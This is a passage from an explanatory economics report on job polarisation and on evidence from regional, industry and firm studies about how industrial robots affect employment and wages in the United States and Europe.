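Demand for these services also had to grow for the newcomers to find work. Autor and Dorn argued that cheaper goods are a poor substitute for services. A family that saves money on a television still has to pay someone to cut its hair or look after a grandparent, so it spends some of the savings on such services.

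They tested this account by comparing local labour markets. Places that had specialised in routine work adopted more computers and moved more of their less educated workers into service jobs, and earnings there grew at both ends of the scale. This is better evidence than the national totals, because an ageing population or more eating out would also have raised service employment in places with few routine jobs. Routine-heavy places may still have differed in some other way that affected the results.

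The new jobs were often worse than the old ones. *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market* (Deming, Ong and Summers, 2025) describes how production jobs, which had often been unionised, were replaced by service jobs with lower pay and fewer protections. Service jobs such as care work were also physically demanding, which was a change for former office workers but not for former factory workers.

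### Western Europe

In *Explaining job polarization*, Goos, Manning and Salomons (2014) extended the evidence to 16 Western European countries between 1993 and 2010. They counted weekly hours worked and ranked 21 occupations by average pay across all the years and countries. The four lowest-paid and the eight highest-paid occupations both grew relative to the nine in the middle. The year-by-year trends were fairly steady, so a recession at either end of the period is unlikely to have produced the result.

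Their German data cover only full-time employees, so they leave out a lot of low-paid part-time work. An average over 16 countries can also hide large differences between them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, notes that lower-skill occupations gained share of employment in many countries but not all.

Germany, Spain and Sweden are among the disputed cases because another way of ranking jobs shows upgrading in all three. British jobs polarised when ranked by pay, but moved upwards when ranked by education, prestige or job satisfaction. The share of jobs held by production workers and office clerks fell in all four countries, so the dispute is again mostly about the lowest-ranked jobs.

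Britain may be an unusually strong case. According to the UK Department for Business, Innovation and Skills' *Hollowing out and future of the labour market*, low-level service jobs grew more there than in many other European countries. In an earlier version of their study, Goos, Manning and Salomons (2011) found that changes in the institutions through which employers and unions set wages did little to explain polarisation in Europe.

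### Pay did not follow employment

Wage polarisation means that pay at the bottom and the top rises relative to the middle. It should accompany job polarisation if technology raises demand for low-paid work relative to middle-paid work and nothing else changes, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for job polarisation.

In Britain, the number of low-paid jobs grew while their pay fell further behind. Goos and Manning found that occupations that paid 10% more in 1977 had about 2.5% more wage growth by 1995. They regarded this as a problem for the routine-task hypothesis. More women entering the labour market could explain only a small part of the pattern, and they suggested that weaker unions, lower minimum wages and less generous benefits might have held down pay at the bottom. The UK Department for Business, Innovation and Skills likewise reports that wages grew fastest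 in high-ranking jobs and slowest in low-ranking ones.

Lawrence Mishel, John Schmitt and Heidi Shierholz made the most sustained American criticism of the theory, in work for the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank. They accept that occupations' shares of employment shifted. But the theory implies that relative pay should rise in growing occupations and fall in shrinking ones, and they found little or no such connection from one decade to the next.

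The timing is also a problem. For American women, Mishel et al. (2013) compare the share of low-paid service work with the gap between median pay and pay at the 10th percentile (one worker in ten earns less than this).

| Period | Change in low-paid service share (points a year) | Change in pay gap (approx. % a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1973–79 | −0.40 | −2.4 |
| 1979–89 | −0.03 | +2.2 |
| 1989–2000 | −0.06 | −0.5 |
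| 2000–07 | +0.21 | +0.4 |

The pay gap widened when service workers' share grew, but it should have narrowed if rising demand for them had been driving pay. In the 1980s their share hardly changed, yet the lowest-paid women fell behind quickly while inflation was eroding the federal minimum wage.

Defenders of the theory can answer, as Autor does in a later review that Equitable Growth summarises, that displaced middle-wage workers push down pay at the bottom. This answer is reasonable and fits the British figures, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because it can then explain both a rise in pay at the bottom, when people want more services, and a fall, when more people supply them.

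Polarisation can also widen inequality without changing what any occupation pays, because it leaves fewer people in the middle. Goos and Manning estimated this effect by taking British workers in 1976, keeping their wages fixed and giving more weight to those in occupations that later grew. In the published version (2007), they attribute to polarisation one-third of the rise in the pay gap between the middle and the bottom, and half of the rise in the gap between the top and the middle. The American criticism does not undermine this calculation, but it weakens any claim that technology explains which occupations got raises.

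### Did it start before computers?

Zsófia Bárány and Christian Siegel argued in *Job Polarization and Structural Change* (2018) that job polarisation in the United States began in the 1950s, long before offices had personal computers. They attributed it largely to the shift of employment from manufacturing to services.

Long-run employment shares suggest that the decline of middle-paid jobs began early. In the Economic Policy Institute's *Occupational Employment Trends, 1959–2007*, middle-wage occupations fell from 65.7% of American employment in 1959 to 60.6% in 1979 and 48.0% in 2007. The decline sped up from about 2.5 percentage points per decade before 1979 to 4.5 afterwards. Computers therefore cannot have started the decline, but they may well have made it faster.

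The same figures give weaker evidence of growth at the bottom. High-wage occupations gained 12.1 percentage points between 1959 and 1999, while occupations outside the high and middle groups gained only 2.2, so for most of the period the American labour market was upgrading more than it was polarising. The occupations outside those two groups then gained another 2.4 points in the next eight years, rising from 15.6% to 18.0% by 2007.

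Middle-paid physical and clerical jobs declined at different times, a difference that is also lost when they are treated as one group. According to Deming and colleagues, blue-collar work stayed at around 40% of American employment from 1880 to 1960, then lost about 4 percentage points a decade and reached 20% by 2010. Office and administrative work grew rapidly between 1940 and 1970. Its share of employment fell by 12% in the decade to 2012 and by 22% in the decade after that.

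Deming and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Autor and others that helps to explain the gap. It linked patents to occupations and found that between 1940 and 1980, production workers were highly exposed to inventions that replace labour, and office clerks to inventions that make labour more productive. Clerical jobs were growing in number in those decades, while machines were already displacing factory workers.

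These changes were slow by historical standards. Deming and colleagues measure "churn" by adding up the size of the change in each occupational group's share of employment over a decade, whether it rose or fell. Churn was lower from 1990 to 2017 than in any other period since 1880. It was highest between 1940 and 1970, when farming's share of employment fell by more than 13 percentage points and railway jobs gave way to road transport.

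### Occupations are not workers

Ranking occupations by average pay treats everyone in an occupation as if they earned the same. A chef at an expensive restaurant and a cook at a roadside diner may be put in the same low-paid group. The ranking also does not show changes in pay within an occupation.

Jennifer Hunt and Ryan Nunn, in *Has U.S. Employment Really Polarized?* (2022), sorted individual American workers by hourly wage, using pay bands fixed in inflation-adjusted terms. The share of workers in the middle had fallen since 1973, consistent with the polarisation studies. But the share in the top band had risen strongly and the share in the bottom band had fallen slightly, so by this measure there was no polarisation.

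Goos and Manning had anticipated part of this objection. They worked out which percentiles of the British pay scale each occupation drew its workers from, then used the growth of occupations to predict employment at every percentile. Predicted employment grew below the 11th percentile and above the 86th, and fell or stagnated in between. This method allows for the chef and the cook, but it assumes that each occupation keeps drawing on the same parts of the pay scale. It therefore cannot detect when everyone in a low-paid occupation becomes better off, a change that fixed pay bands can detect.

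Counting workers by occupation shows whether the economy is creating more care and kitchen jobs, but finding out whether more people earn very little requires counting them by wage.

### The change of pattern after 2010

American job polarisation was strongest between 2000 and 2010 and much weaker from 2010 to 2016. Deming and colleagues calculate that between 2016 and 2022, low-paid and middle-paid occupations each lost about 2 percentage points of employment share, while high-paid occupations gained slightly more than 4. Because the low-paid share also fell, this is upgrading, as in the worked example, rather than polarisation.

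Low-paid service jobs had stopped growing by the early 2010s. Employment in food service and personal care fell sharply in 2020 because of the pandemic and had only partly recovered by 2024, so recent figures exaggerate the longer-term change. Service employment is now roughly back to its early-2000s level, except in health support, which includes home health aides.

Deming and colleagues think the main cause was the rising cost of low-paid labour. They cite *The Unexpected Compression* (2023), by Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew, which found that after the pandemic, American pay rose faster at the bottom of the scale than higher up, as employers competed for scarce workers. If machines had been taking the jobs, pay would probably have fallen along with employment. Instead, pay rose as the jobs' share of employment shrank, which looks more like a shortage of people willing to do the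 work at the old wage.

Higher wages may still lead employers to automate later, as in Acemoglu and Loebbing's model. Deming and colleagues mention self-service checkouts as a possible example.

Deming and colleagues see the clearest sign of technology displacing low-paid workers in retail sales. The United States had 850,000 fewer retail sales workers in 2023 than in 2013, although the economy added more than 19 million jobs. Online retailers had been using AI since at least the mid-2010s to set prices, recommend products and manage stock, which helped them take business from large shops. Deming and colleagues call the evidence for an AI effect suggestive, which seems right, because online shopping would have taken some business from shops even without AI.

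As sales jobs declined, online retail created work for stockers, order fillers and drivers of light delivery trucks. Software thus shifted low-paid work from talking to customers towards lifting and driving, and at least some of the new work was more physical than the old.

At the top of the pay scale, jobs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics grew from 6.5% of American employment in 2010 to nearly 10% in 2024. About 60% of that growth was in computer occupations. Meanwhile, secretarial, billing and similar office jobs had lost more than half of their 1990 share of employment. Non-routine knowledge work was therefore already growing, and routine knowledge work shrinking, before generative AI came into wide use.

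### Robots, software or something else

Occupational shares record where people work and contain no information about the machines around them. To connect the two, economists score each occupation by how routine it is. Goos and colleagues used an index that Autor and Dorn had developed:

routine intensity = log(routine score) − log(abstract score) − log(manual score)

The abstract score covers planning, managing and mathematical reasoning, and the manual score covers coordination of eye, hand and foot. The routine score is a simple average of the ratings for working to set limits and standards, which represents routine cognitive work, and for finger dexterity, which represents routine manual work. A clerk can therefore get the same routine score for cognitive work as an assembler gets for manual work. When employment falls in occupations with high scores, the index doesn't show whether software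 or robots were responsible.

Middle-paid jobs involved plenty of both routine cognitive and routine manual work. Goos and Manning divided American workers in 1983 into thirds by the pay of their occupations and counted how many in each third had jobs with above-average routine content. In the middle third, 63% did for cognitive tasks and 58% did for manual tasks, both well above the shares in the top and bottom thirds.

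Routine jobs also tend to be easier to move abroad. Goos and colleagues found a correlation of 0.46 between routine intensity and a measure of how easily an occupation can be offshored. They also examined 460 news reports of European companies moving work abroad and could identify the affected occupations in 415. Offshoring affected both factory and office work, with plant operators and office clerks each appearing far more often than the average occupation.

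Their model combines technology and offshoring, and can account for much of the polarisation in Western Europe. In the 2011 version, technology was the more important of the two. But the model represents technology as a steady trend that affects routine occupations more than others. It includes no counts of robots or computers, so the estimate would be the same if some other long-running change had hit routine work equally hard. Nor can the estimate be divided into a part for welding machines and a part for accounting software.

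## Regional and industry studies of industrial robots

Counts of robots come closer than shares of employment to separating the effects of robots from those of software. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry association, surveys robot suppliers every year and covers about 90% of the world market. Its counts leave out single-purpose machines such as conveyors, cranes and lifts.

The International Federation of Robotics counts robots by country and industry but not by town, so economists have either compared industries directly or estimated each place's exposure to robots from its mix of industries, known as shift-share exposure. Most of their studies find that robots reduce routine factory work, at least in rich countries. Economists disagree about whether new jobs elsewhere make up for the loss.

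### American commuting zones

In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) compared the 722 commuting zones that cover the mainland United States. A commuting zone is an area where most people both live and work. The mainland gained about one robot per 1,000 workers between 1993 and 2007.

Acemoglu and Restrepo used robot adoption in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden as their instrument. These countries were ahead of the United States in robotics, largely because their populations were ageing and their factories were short of middle-aged workers. They left out Germany because it was too far ahead.

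For each of 19 industries, they measured how many robots the five countries added per worker, then subtracted the robots that the industry would have added just to keep up with its own growth:

adjusted robot growth = (robots added ÷ workers) − (output growth × robots at start ÷ workers)

Acemoglu and Restrepo weighted these figures by each industry's share of a zone's employment in 1970, well before the robots arrived, to predict the zone's exposure to American robots. The American counts have no industry detail before 2004, so the researchers scaled up the growth from 2004 to 2007 to cover the whole period.

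"Robots and Jobs: Evidence from US Labor Markets" (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) found that one more robot per 1,000 workers lowered the share of a commuting zone's population employed in the private sector by 0.39 percentage points and hourly wages there by 0.77%, relative to zones that gained no robots. The comparison adjusted for differences in age, education, race, industry mix, routine jobs and competition from Chinese imports.

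The invented town where 40% of workers make cars was exposed to 2 robots per 1,000 workers. Its employment rate would therefore end up 0.78 percentage points lower than in a similar town without robots, and its wages about 1.5% lower. If the town has 100,000 adults and 60,000 workers, it gains 120 robots and loses 780 jobs, or 6.5 jobs per robot.

Two findings support a causal interpretation. Between 1970 and 1990, employment and wages followed much the same path in the zones that later gained robots as they did elsewhere, so these zones were not already in decline. Output grew in the industries that adopted the most robots, while their employment and labour's share of their income fell. Falling demand would have reduced output too.

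### From one town to the whole country

Newspapers usually quote smaller, national figures. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that one more robot per 1,000 workers lowers the national employment rate by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. The fall in employment is about 3.3 jobs per robot, or 400,000 jobs for the robots installed between 1993 and 2007.

The local estimate is larger because an exposed town bears most of the losses but shares the gains with everyone else. When a car plant automates, its former workers spend less in local shops, and those shops cut jobs too. But buyers in every state benefit from cheaper cars, and the extra profits go to shareholders who may live anywhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that wage income fell in exposed zones, while other income, such as dividends, did not change measurably.

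The national figures therefore depend on a model of trade between towns. Acemoglu and Restrepo assumed, among other things, that in the tasks robots take over, they cut production costs by about 30% and each does the work of three people. They report that reasonable changes to these assumptions make little difference, but advise more caution about the national figures than the local ones. An earlier version of *Robots and Jobs* gave ranges instead, with the employment rate falling by 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points and wages by 0.25% to 0.5%.

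By either measure, robots had a modest effect on American employment in this period. Acemoglu and Restrepo calculate that the growth of Chinese imports lowered local employment rates by about 1 point, two and a half times as much as robots did. When they extended the data to 2014, robots' local effect on employment was about 40% smaller, but their effect on wages was about 40% larger. They suggest that wages kept falling in exposed zones and that this brought back some of the lost jobs.

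### Who lost work and pay in the United States

Most of the American occupations that lost jobs to robots were routine manual ones. Machinists, assemblers, material handlers and welders had some of the largest losses, and no group of occupations clearly gained. Robots may have created some jobs for engineers or technicians, but not many in the places where jobs were lost.

Employment also fell outside factories, in construction, retail and personal services, whose customers had less to spend. Manufacturing accounted for only about a third of the total fall in local employment. Men lost more work than women, mainly in factories, while women's losses were more pronounced outside manufacturing.

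About three-quarters of the additional people without jobs stopped looking for work, and the rest counted as unemployed. Claims for retirement and disability benefits rose in exposed zones. Relatively few people seem to have moved away, although the migration estimates are imprecise.

Wages fell most clearly in the bottom 35% of the pay scale. Among workers without a college degree, the fall extended up to the 85th percentile. Factory work had often paid well for people with little formal education, so losing it could also affect low-paid workers who had never worked near a robot. In an interview for Brown's *A new study measures the actual impact of robots on jobs*, Acemoglu said that displaced factory workers "take other jobs from lower wage workers".

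Computers had a different effect. Acemoglu and Restrepo calculated each zone's exposure to investment in information technology the same way they did for robots. Employment did no worse in zones with more of this investment, and wages grew slightly faster. They attribute the difference to robots taking over workers' tasks, which much other equipment does not do. But a zone's total can hide losses among clerks if programmers gain as many jobs. The equipment also could not write letters or hold conversations, as newer AI systems can.

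### German districts

Germany has far more robots per worker than the United States, and its factories also lost jobs to them. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) uses social security records for 402 German districts from 1994 to 2014. It follows the American design, with robot adoption in seven other European countries as the instrument.

The study estimates that each robot eliminated 1.7 manufacturing jobs and added 2.0 jobs in the rest of the local economy. The net effect on total employment is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An earlier version, *German Robots*, estimated a loss of two manufacturing jobs per robot and also found no evidence of total job losses.

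Almost all of the offsetting jobs were in business services, meaning services sold to other firms, such as software, consulting, cleaning and security. Hotels, restaurants and hairdressers gained very few. Some of the new service jobs may have been existing jobs that were outsourced. German firms were contracting out more of their work in these years, and when a cleaner moves from a car plant's payroll to a contractor's, the figures show one factory job lost and one service job gained. Dauth and colleagues mention that automation may have sped up this outsourcing, but do not estimate how much of the gain in service jobs outsourcing explains.

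Average pay in the exposed districts barely changed. It fell slightly in manufacturing and rose slightly in services, although neither change is statistically significant under the strictest test.

The German records track people as they move between employers, so Dauth and colleagues could work out where the missing factory jobs would have been. The table breaks down, in per cent, the effect of one more robot per 1,000 workers on a district's factory employment.

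| Factory workers in 2014, by where they were in 1994 | Effect on factory employment |
|---|---|
| At the same plant | +0.17 |
| At another factory in the district | −0.25 |
| Not yet in the labour market | −0.25 |
| In another sector or district, or without a job | −0.14 |
| Total | −0.47 |

Robots made German factory workers more likely to stay with their original employer. Three-quarters of that increase came from people who changed occupations at the same plant, usually to one with less routine work and higher typical pay. Workers who left had more trouble finding another factory job.

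Young people accounted for about half of the net loss of factory jobs, because factories hired fewer of them. They started in services instead, where the number of young workers rose by more than it fell in factories. In exposed districts, more people under 30 had degrees and fewer had completed apprenticeships. This was probably an improvement for some of them, but an 18-year-old who would have become a well-paid machinist and now works for a cleaning contractor is worse off. The totals do not separate these two groups.

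Strong unions may have limited the loss of factory jobs. One more robot per 1,000 workers reduced factory employment by about 0.26% in districts where union membership was above the median, compared with 0.75% where it was below. Robots also raised workers' chances of staying at their original plant about twice as much in the more unionised districts. Both employment estimates are imprecise, and Dauth and colleagues warn that the two groups of districts may differ in other ways.

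### Disputes over shift-share estimates

The most obvious weakness in Acemoglu and Restrepo's design is its reliance on the American car industry. The share of workers who make cars explains 67% of the variation in exposure to robots between commuting zones. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Sorkin and Swift (2018) devised a way to calculate how heavily a shift-share estimate relies on each industry, and by their method the car industry accounts for between 50% and 90% of the weight. If carmaking towns suffered for some other reason, the estimate could include damage that robots didn't cause.

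Acemoglu and Restrepo tested whether the car industry alone explained their results by separating robots in car plants from robots elsewhere. In their main comparison, one more robot per 1,000 workers lowered the employment rate by 0.46 percentage points if it was in a car plant and by 0.37 points if it was elsewhere. Dropping the ten most exposed commuting zones, including Detroit, made the estimated loss larger. The effect of robots outside the car industry is statistically clear without relying on Detroit, which is good evidence that the car industry alone does not explain the employment losses. The study does not prove that robots caused the car industry's own losses.

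The number of towns also makes shift-share estimates look more precise than they are. Two towns that both make plastics will both suffer if demand for plastics falls, so they are not independent evidence. With 722 zones but only 19 industries, the usual standard errors, which measure uncertainty, can be too small. Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel (2018) and Adão and colleagues (2019) each proposed a correction. Acemoglu and Restrepo applied the first correction and found no systematic change, probably because they had already allowed for the main shocks to American industry.

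The correction matters more in Germany. The estimated effect on factory employment is −0.47%, with an ordinary standard error of 0.16 and a corrected one of 0.29. Economists usually want an estimate to be about twice its standard error before they rule out chance. This estimate is almost three times the ordinary error but only 1.6 times the corrected one, and the ratio for service jobs is also 1.6 after correction. The finding that gains in services offset losses in factories is therefore plausible, but much less certain than it looks from the job counts per robot.

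Before the robots arrived, German districts that would later receive many of them were gaining factory jobs faster than other districts. This makes it less likely that the later losses merely continued an older decline, but it also means that employment trends in the two groups of districts already differed.

Chinese competition could have undermined the instrument by hitting the same industries in Europe and America at once, but within manufacturing, the American industries that adopted the most robots tended to face less of it. Allowing for imports from Mexico, offshoring, and exports from Germany, Japan and South Korea also left the American results much the same. Allowing for the decline of paper, printing and textiles mattered more. These industries used few robots and were shrinking for unrelated reasons, and without this adjustment the estimated loss of jobs would be about 30% smaller.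 The adjustment is sensible because comparing robot-heavy towns with towns whose textile mills were declining would understate the jobs lost to robots.

### Comparisons between countries and industries

Comparisons of industries find more favorable effects from robots than regional studies do. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, in *Robots at Work* (2018), compared industries in 17 rich countries between 1993 and 2007. They found that robots raised productivity and wages and did not reduce total employment, although they did reduce low-skilled workers' share of employment.

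de Vries, Gentile and colleagues (2020), in *The Rise of Robots and the Fall of Routine Jobs*, used a similar method for 19 industries in 37 countries from 2005 to 2015. Their instrument was the share of an industry's tasks that robots are technically able to do, which is high in car assembly and low in sewing clothes. They also found no fall in total employment. But where robots spread faster, routine manual jobs made up a shrinking share of an industry's workforce.

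That shift occurred only in high-income countries. De Vries and colleagues attribute this to the cost of labour. Where wages are low, a robot that can do the task may still cost more than the worker, as it did for the packer on $18 an hour.

China is the world's largest buyer of industrial robots, although its wages are below those of rich countries, so it does not fit this explanation neatly. According to a 2019 study by Cheng and others, cited by de Vries and colleagues, Chinese wages were rising as robots spread, and the working-age population was growing more slowly. Firms also bought robots to improve quality and expand production, and the government subsidised the robotics industry. A factory that buys robots to expand may also hire people, so the number of robots in a country is a poor guide to the number of jobs lost there.

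Robots can also displace workers abroad, and counts of domestic jobs leave out these losses. In a 2018 study, Faber found that robot adoption in the United States reduced the demand for labour in Mexican industries that export there. The affected workers included low-educated machine operators and technicians, as well as managers and professionals.

Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2024) found that cheaper robots raised employment in Japan, one of the countries where robot technology is most advanced. This is the most favourable result for workers among the national studies.

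### Robots and relative pay

Robots probably contributed to the wage gap between the middle and the top of the American labour market. Adachi, in *Robots and wage polarisation*, measured how the cost of buying Japanese robots changed for different occupations between 1990 and 2007. He used this to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily employers switch from workers to robots as robots get cheaper:

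elasticity = % change in robots per worker ÷ % fall in the cost of robots relative to wages

Adachi estimates that in production and material-moving jobs, a 1% fall in the relative cost of robots raised the number of robots per worker by up to 3% (an elasticity of up to 3). The elasticity was much lower in other occupations, and lower for other machinery. Adachi calculates that robots held down pay in middle-paid occupations and contributed to a 6.4% increase in the ratio of pay at the 90th percentile to median pay.

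Adachi's result matches the theory that machines take middle-paid work first, while Acemoglu and Restrepo found the clearest wage losses in the bottom third. The two results are compatible because Adachi ranks occupations by pay, whereas Acemoglu and Restrepo rank individual workers within local economies. The occupations closest to robots, such as machine operating, were near the middle of Adachi's ranking. Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate also includes shop workers and others who lost out when factory workers had less money to spend or competed for their jobs.

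In Europe, manual workers who kept their jobs seem to have done better. In *The effects of automation on workers' wages*, Madoń (2024) grouped workers in 20 European countries by the four types of task and compared each group's median wage in each sector with the national median from 2010 to 2018. Robots raised the relative pay of both routine and non-routine manual workers but had no effect on that of non-routine cognitive workers, who were already the best paid.

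The gain for non-routine manual workers was more than twice as large in Eastern Europe as in the West. Eastern European countries had fewer robots per worker, and many of those robots arrived with new foreign-owned car plants as the industry expanded. Western European firms more often used robots to save on high labour costs, and the share of routine manual workers fell only in the West.

Median pay can rise without any worker getting a raise, for example when a Western factory replaces its lowest-paid assemblers and the higher-paid ones remain. Madoń mentions other possible causes of higher median pay, including better skills, higher productivity and the closure of weaker, lower-paying firms. His data exclude firms with ten or fewer employees and people who have lost their jobs, so they cannot show whether manual workers as a whole gained.

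### Why the results differ

The table sets the main results side by side.

| Study | Comparison | Years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Restrepo | US commuting zones | 1990–2007 | Lower employment and wages |
| Dauth and colleagues | German districts | 1994–2014 | Fewer factory jobs, more service jobs, no clear change in total |
| Graetz and Michaels | Industries in 17 countries | 1993–2007 | Higher wages, no fall in total employment, less low-skilled work |
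| de Vries and colleagues | Industries in 37 countries | 2005–2015 | Smaller share of routine manual jobs in rich countries |
| Adachi | US occupations | 1990–2007 | Lower relative pay in the middle |
| Madoń | Sectors in 20 European countries | 2010–2018 | Higher relative pay for manual workers |

American and German factories seem to have lost similar numbers of workers per robot. If manufacturing accounted for a third of the six jobs that each robot eliminated in an American commuting zone, then about two of them were factory jobs, compared with 1.7 in Germany. Dauth and colleagues, however, put the German displacement effect at about half the American one. The two countries differ more in services, which shrank around American factories and grew around German ones.

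Exports are one likely reason. Germany's car industry exports worldwide, so a German plant that cuts its costs can sell many more cars, and it then needs more software, transport, cleaning and security. Dauth and colleagues found that the gain in service jobs came from robots in the car industry, while robots of all kinds reduced factory employment. Workers who keep their jobs at a German plant also keep spending locally, while those laid off by an American plant spend less in local shops, which probably explains much of the contrast between the two countries in construction, retail and personal services.

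Regional and industry studies disagree partly because they compare different things. An industry study compares car plants with food processors, while a regional study compares towns. If automation at a car plant causes a nearby restaurant to close, the lost jobs count against the town but not against the car industry. Industry studies should therefore show more favourable results wherever robots reduce local spending.

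The difference between the Japanese and US results may also come partly from the choice of instrument. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, using robots for new tasks displaces workers, while improving existing robots displaces nobody and raises employment. European adoption, the instrument for the United States, measures the spread of robots into new tasks. Falling robot prices, the instrument for Japan, capture both the spread into new tasks and gains in existing uses, because they also benefit factories that already have robots.

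The results may also depend on the type of machine studied. Madoń cites a 2023 study by Mann and Püttmann that used patents to measure all kinds of automation in the United States, including software. In that study, automation also reduced manufacturing employment, but growth in service jobs more than offset the loss. The gains were weaker in places with many routine jobs. If that is right, industrial robots were an unusually harmful form of automation for American workers, and estimates of their effects should not be applied to automation in general.

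The German and Japanese results cover years in which the American study found losses, so a change in the technology cannot explain why the countries' results differ. Timing could help explain why Madoń found gains after 2010, since some Western European factories had by then replaced many of the workers who were easiest for robots to replace.

### Cleaners, carers and drivers

Robots affected many low-paid service workers in these years without doing any of their tasks. After a nearby factory automated, a cleaner in Michigan was more likely to lose work, while a cleaner in Bavaria may have been more likely to find it. Health care was one of the few American sectors where employment may have risen in areas exposed to robots, but the estimates are too imprecise to rely on.

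These results are a poor guide to what would happen if machines took over cleaning, care or driving. In the United States and Western Europe before the 2008 recession, the car industry used 38% of industrial robots, and electronics, plastics, chemicals and metal products used another 32%. The federation's industrial counts leave out driverless lorries. Most of the data also end before 2020, when robots outside factories were still rare.

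Robots may affect jobs differently in care homes and cleaning firms, which mostly serve people nearby. A car plant sells to buyers far away, so the town that loses the jobs gets little of the benefit from cheaper cars. If robots made care much cheaper, local families would benefit directly and might buy more of it, which would save some carers' jobs. But a local market is smaller than the world market for German cars, and a care home that already has enough staff for its residents can expand only if more people need a place.

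## Firm and worker records: who loses when a workplace automates

American and German regions lost factory jobs to robots, but firms that buy robots usually end up employing more people. Both can be true because a firm that cuts its costs with robots can take customers from competitors that have none. Economists compare firms that buy robots with their rivals to see where the jobs go, and they follow individual workers through tax and payroll records to see who loses income.

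### How a firm can grow while its industry shrinks

Suppose that two firms each sell 1,000 chairs a week and employ 100 people. Firm A buys robots and now needs 7 workers for every 100 chairs instead of 10. It lowers its prices, and many of Firm B's customers switch. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Chairs before | Chairs after | Workers before | Workers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A (robots) | 1,000 | 1,600 | 100 | 112 |
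| Firm B (no robots) | 1,000 | 600 | 100 | 60 |
| Both | 2,000 | 2,200 | 200 | 172 |

Firm A gains 12 workers and Firm B loses 40, so the industry has 28 fewer. A difference-in-differences comparison would subtract B's change from A's, giving an estimate that the robots added 52 jobs.

The total depends on where A's extra customers come from. If they would not otherwise have bought a chair, B keeps its 100 workers and the industry gains 12 jobs. If B is in another country, employment rises at home and falls abroad.

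The economist Pablo Mileni Munari calls the loss of customers to an automated competitor a "business-stealing effect". The automated firm is usually the larger one, which can spread the fixed costs of robots over more output.

### Adopters and their competitors

Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020), in *Competing with Robots*, measured both sides of this process in French manufacturing. They identified robot buyers from a government survey, customs and tax records, and robot suppliers' client lists. Only 598 of 55,390 firms bought robots between 2010 and 2015, but those firms accounted for 20% of manufacturing employment. Hours worked grew 10.9% more at the buyers than at comparable firms in the same industry, or 5.4% more if larger firms get more weight.

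They then calculated how much each firm's sales overlapped with those of robot adopters. A 10-percentage-point increase in competitors' adoption was associated with a 2.5% fall in a firm's employment. At the average level of adoption, growth at adopters added 0.7% to an industry's employment and decline at their competitors removed 3.9%, for a net loss of 3.2%. The estimated loss at competitors is statistically significant, but the estimated gain at adopters in this calculation is not. The total also leaves out any jobs that cheaper goods created in other industries.

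Spanish firms followed a similar pattern. *Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2020) used an annual survey of about 1,900 manufacturers, which asked directly about robots from 1990 to 2016. Firms that adopted robots raised their output by 20–25% within four years and their employment by about 10%. But once firms with robots made half of an industry's sales, firms without them had about 10% fewer jobs than they would have had if no firm used robots, and were more likely to close.

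*Robots and Workers* (Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen, 2025) found that Dutch firms that adopted robots increased their output by about 15% and total hours by 4.3% relative to similar firms. Hours fell by 6% at non-adopters for each one-standard-deviation rise (a typical difference between industries) in their competitors' adoption.

A machine operator at a small factory with no robots may therefore be more likely to lose their job than one at a large factory that is installing robots.

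### Which jobs the adopters add

A firm that adopts robots can employ more people overall while needing fewer manual workers. In *Robot Adoption and Labor Market Dynamics*, Humlum (2021) found that Danish firms that adopted robots increased their sales by 20% and their total wage bill by 8%, but spent 20% less on the wages of production workers, such as assemblers and welders. The wage bill grew because the firms spent more on what Humlum calls tech workers, who include skilled technicians, engineers and researchers. Some of the jobs that robots create are therefore partly manual, but an assembler would usually need training to get one.

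The French and Spanish results are better for production workers at adopting firms. In France, their share of hours fell by 1.6 percentage points, but the firms' total hours grew by 10.9%. If production workers started with half of a firm's hours, they would end up with about 7% more. Koch and colleagues found no employment losses among any group of workers at Spanish adopters, including the low-skilled.

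The studies may disagree partly because of measurement, since a wage bill can fall through lower pay or fewer workers. But studies of the same country also disagree. *Automation Firm Size and Skill Groups*, which examines Portuguese firms, cites French research that found gains for production workers and no significant change in the make-up of the workforce.

Humlum also used a model of the Danish economy to estimate what happened to workers outside the adopting firms. He calculates that robots raised average real wages by 0.8% and tech workers' real wages by 3.3%, but lowered manufacturing production workers' real wages by 5.4%. The size of that loss depends heavily on how easily workers in the model can change occupation when pay changes. If they couldn't, the loss would have been eight times as large, or more than 40%.

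### Routine workers and their colleagues

Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen followed individual Dutch workers between 2009 and 2020. They linked customs records of robot imports to tax records of pay and hours, and took workers' occupations from labour force surveys. They treated workers in routine blue-collar jobs, which made up about 11% of jobs in Dutch industry, as directly affected. As a check, they repeated the analysis for occupations whose titles mention tasks robots can do, such as welding or painting, and for workers with little education.

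After a firm adopted robots, its routine blue-collar workers earned about 5.4% less per hour than they otherwise would have, and their colleagues earned 3.4% more. However, these estimates partly reflect who worked at these firms, because firms that later bought robots already employed people with unusually high earning potential in jobs that robots could not do.

The researchers removed this difference by comparing each worker's pay with their own pay at other times. The colleagues' gain shrank to 1.5%, and the routine workers' loss to about 0.8%, which is too small to distinguish from zero. But when they compared people within the same firm and year, routine workers' pay still fell by a statistically significant 2.3% relative to their colleagues'. The evidence that routine workers fell behind their colleagues is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they took a pay cut.

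Routine workers' hours also fell by about 2.7%, and their chance of being employed fell by 1.2 percentage points relative to their co-workers. Combining pay, hours and employment, Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that robots reduced routine workers' personal income by about 1.5% and raised that of their co-workers by the same amount. The researchers suggest that strict Dutch rules on dismissal kept the job losses small. Most of the wage estimates cover only a short period after adoption, so a slow decline in routine jobs could have larger effects.

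Robots had the same uneven effect on workers at competing firms. Firms with more robot-using competitors paid their non-routine staff more, probably because those competitors were trying to hire the same people. A one-standard-deviation rise in competitors' robot adoption lowered routine workers' personal income by about 4.6% relative to that of their non-routine colleagues.

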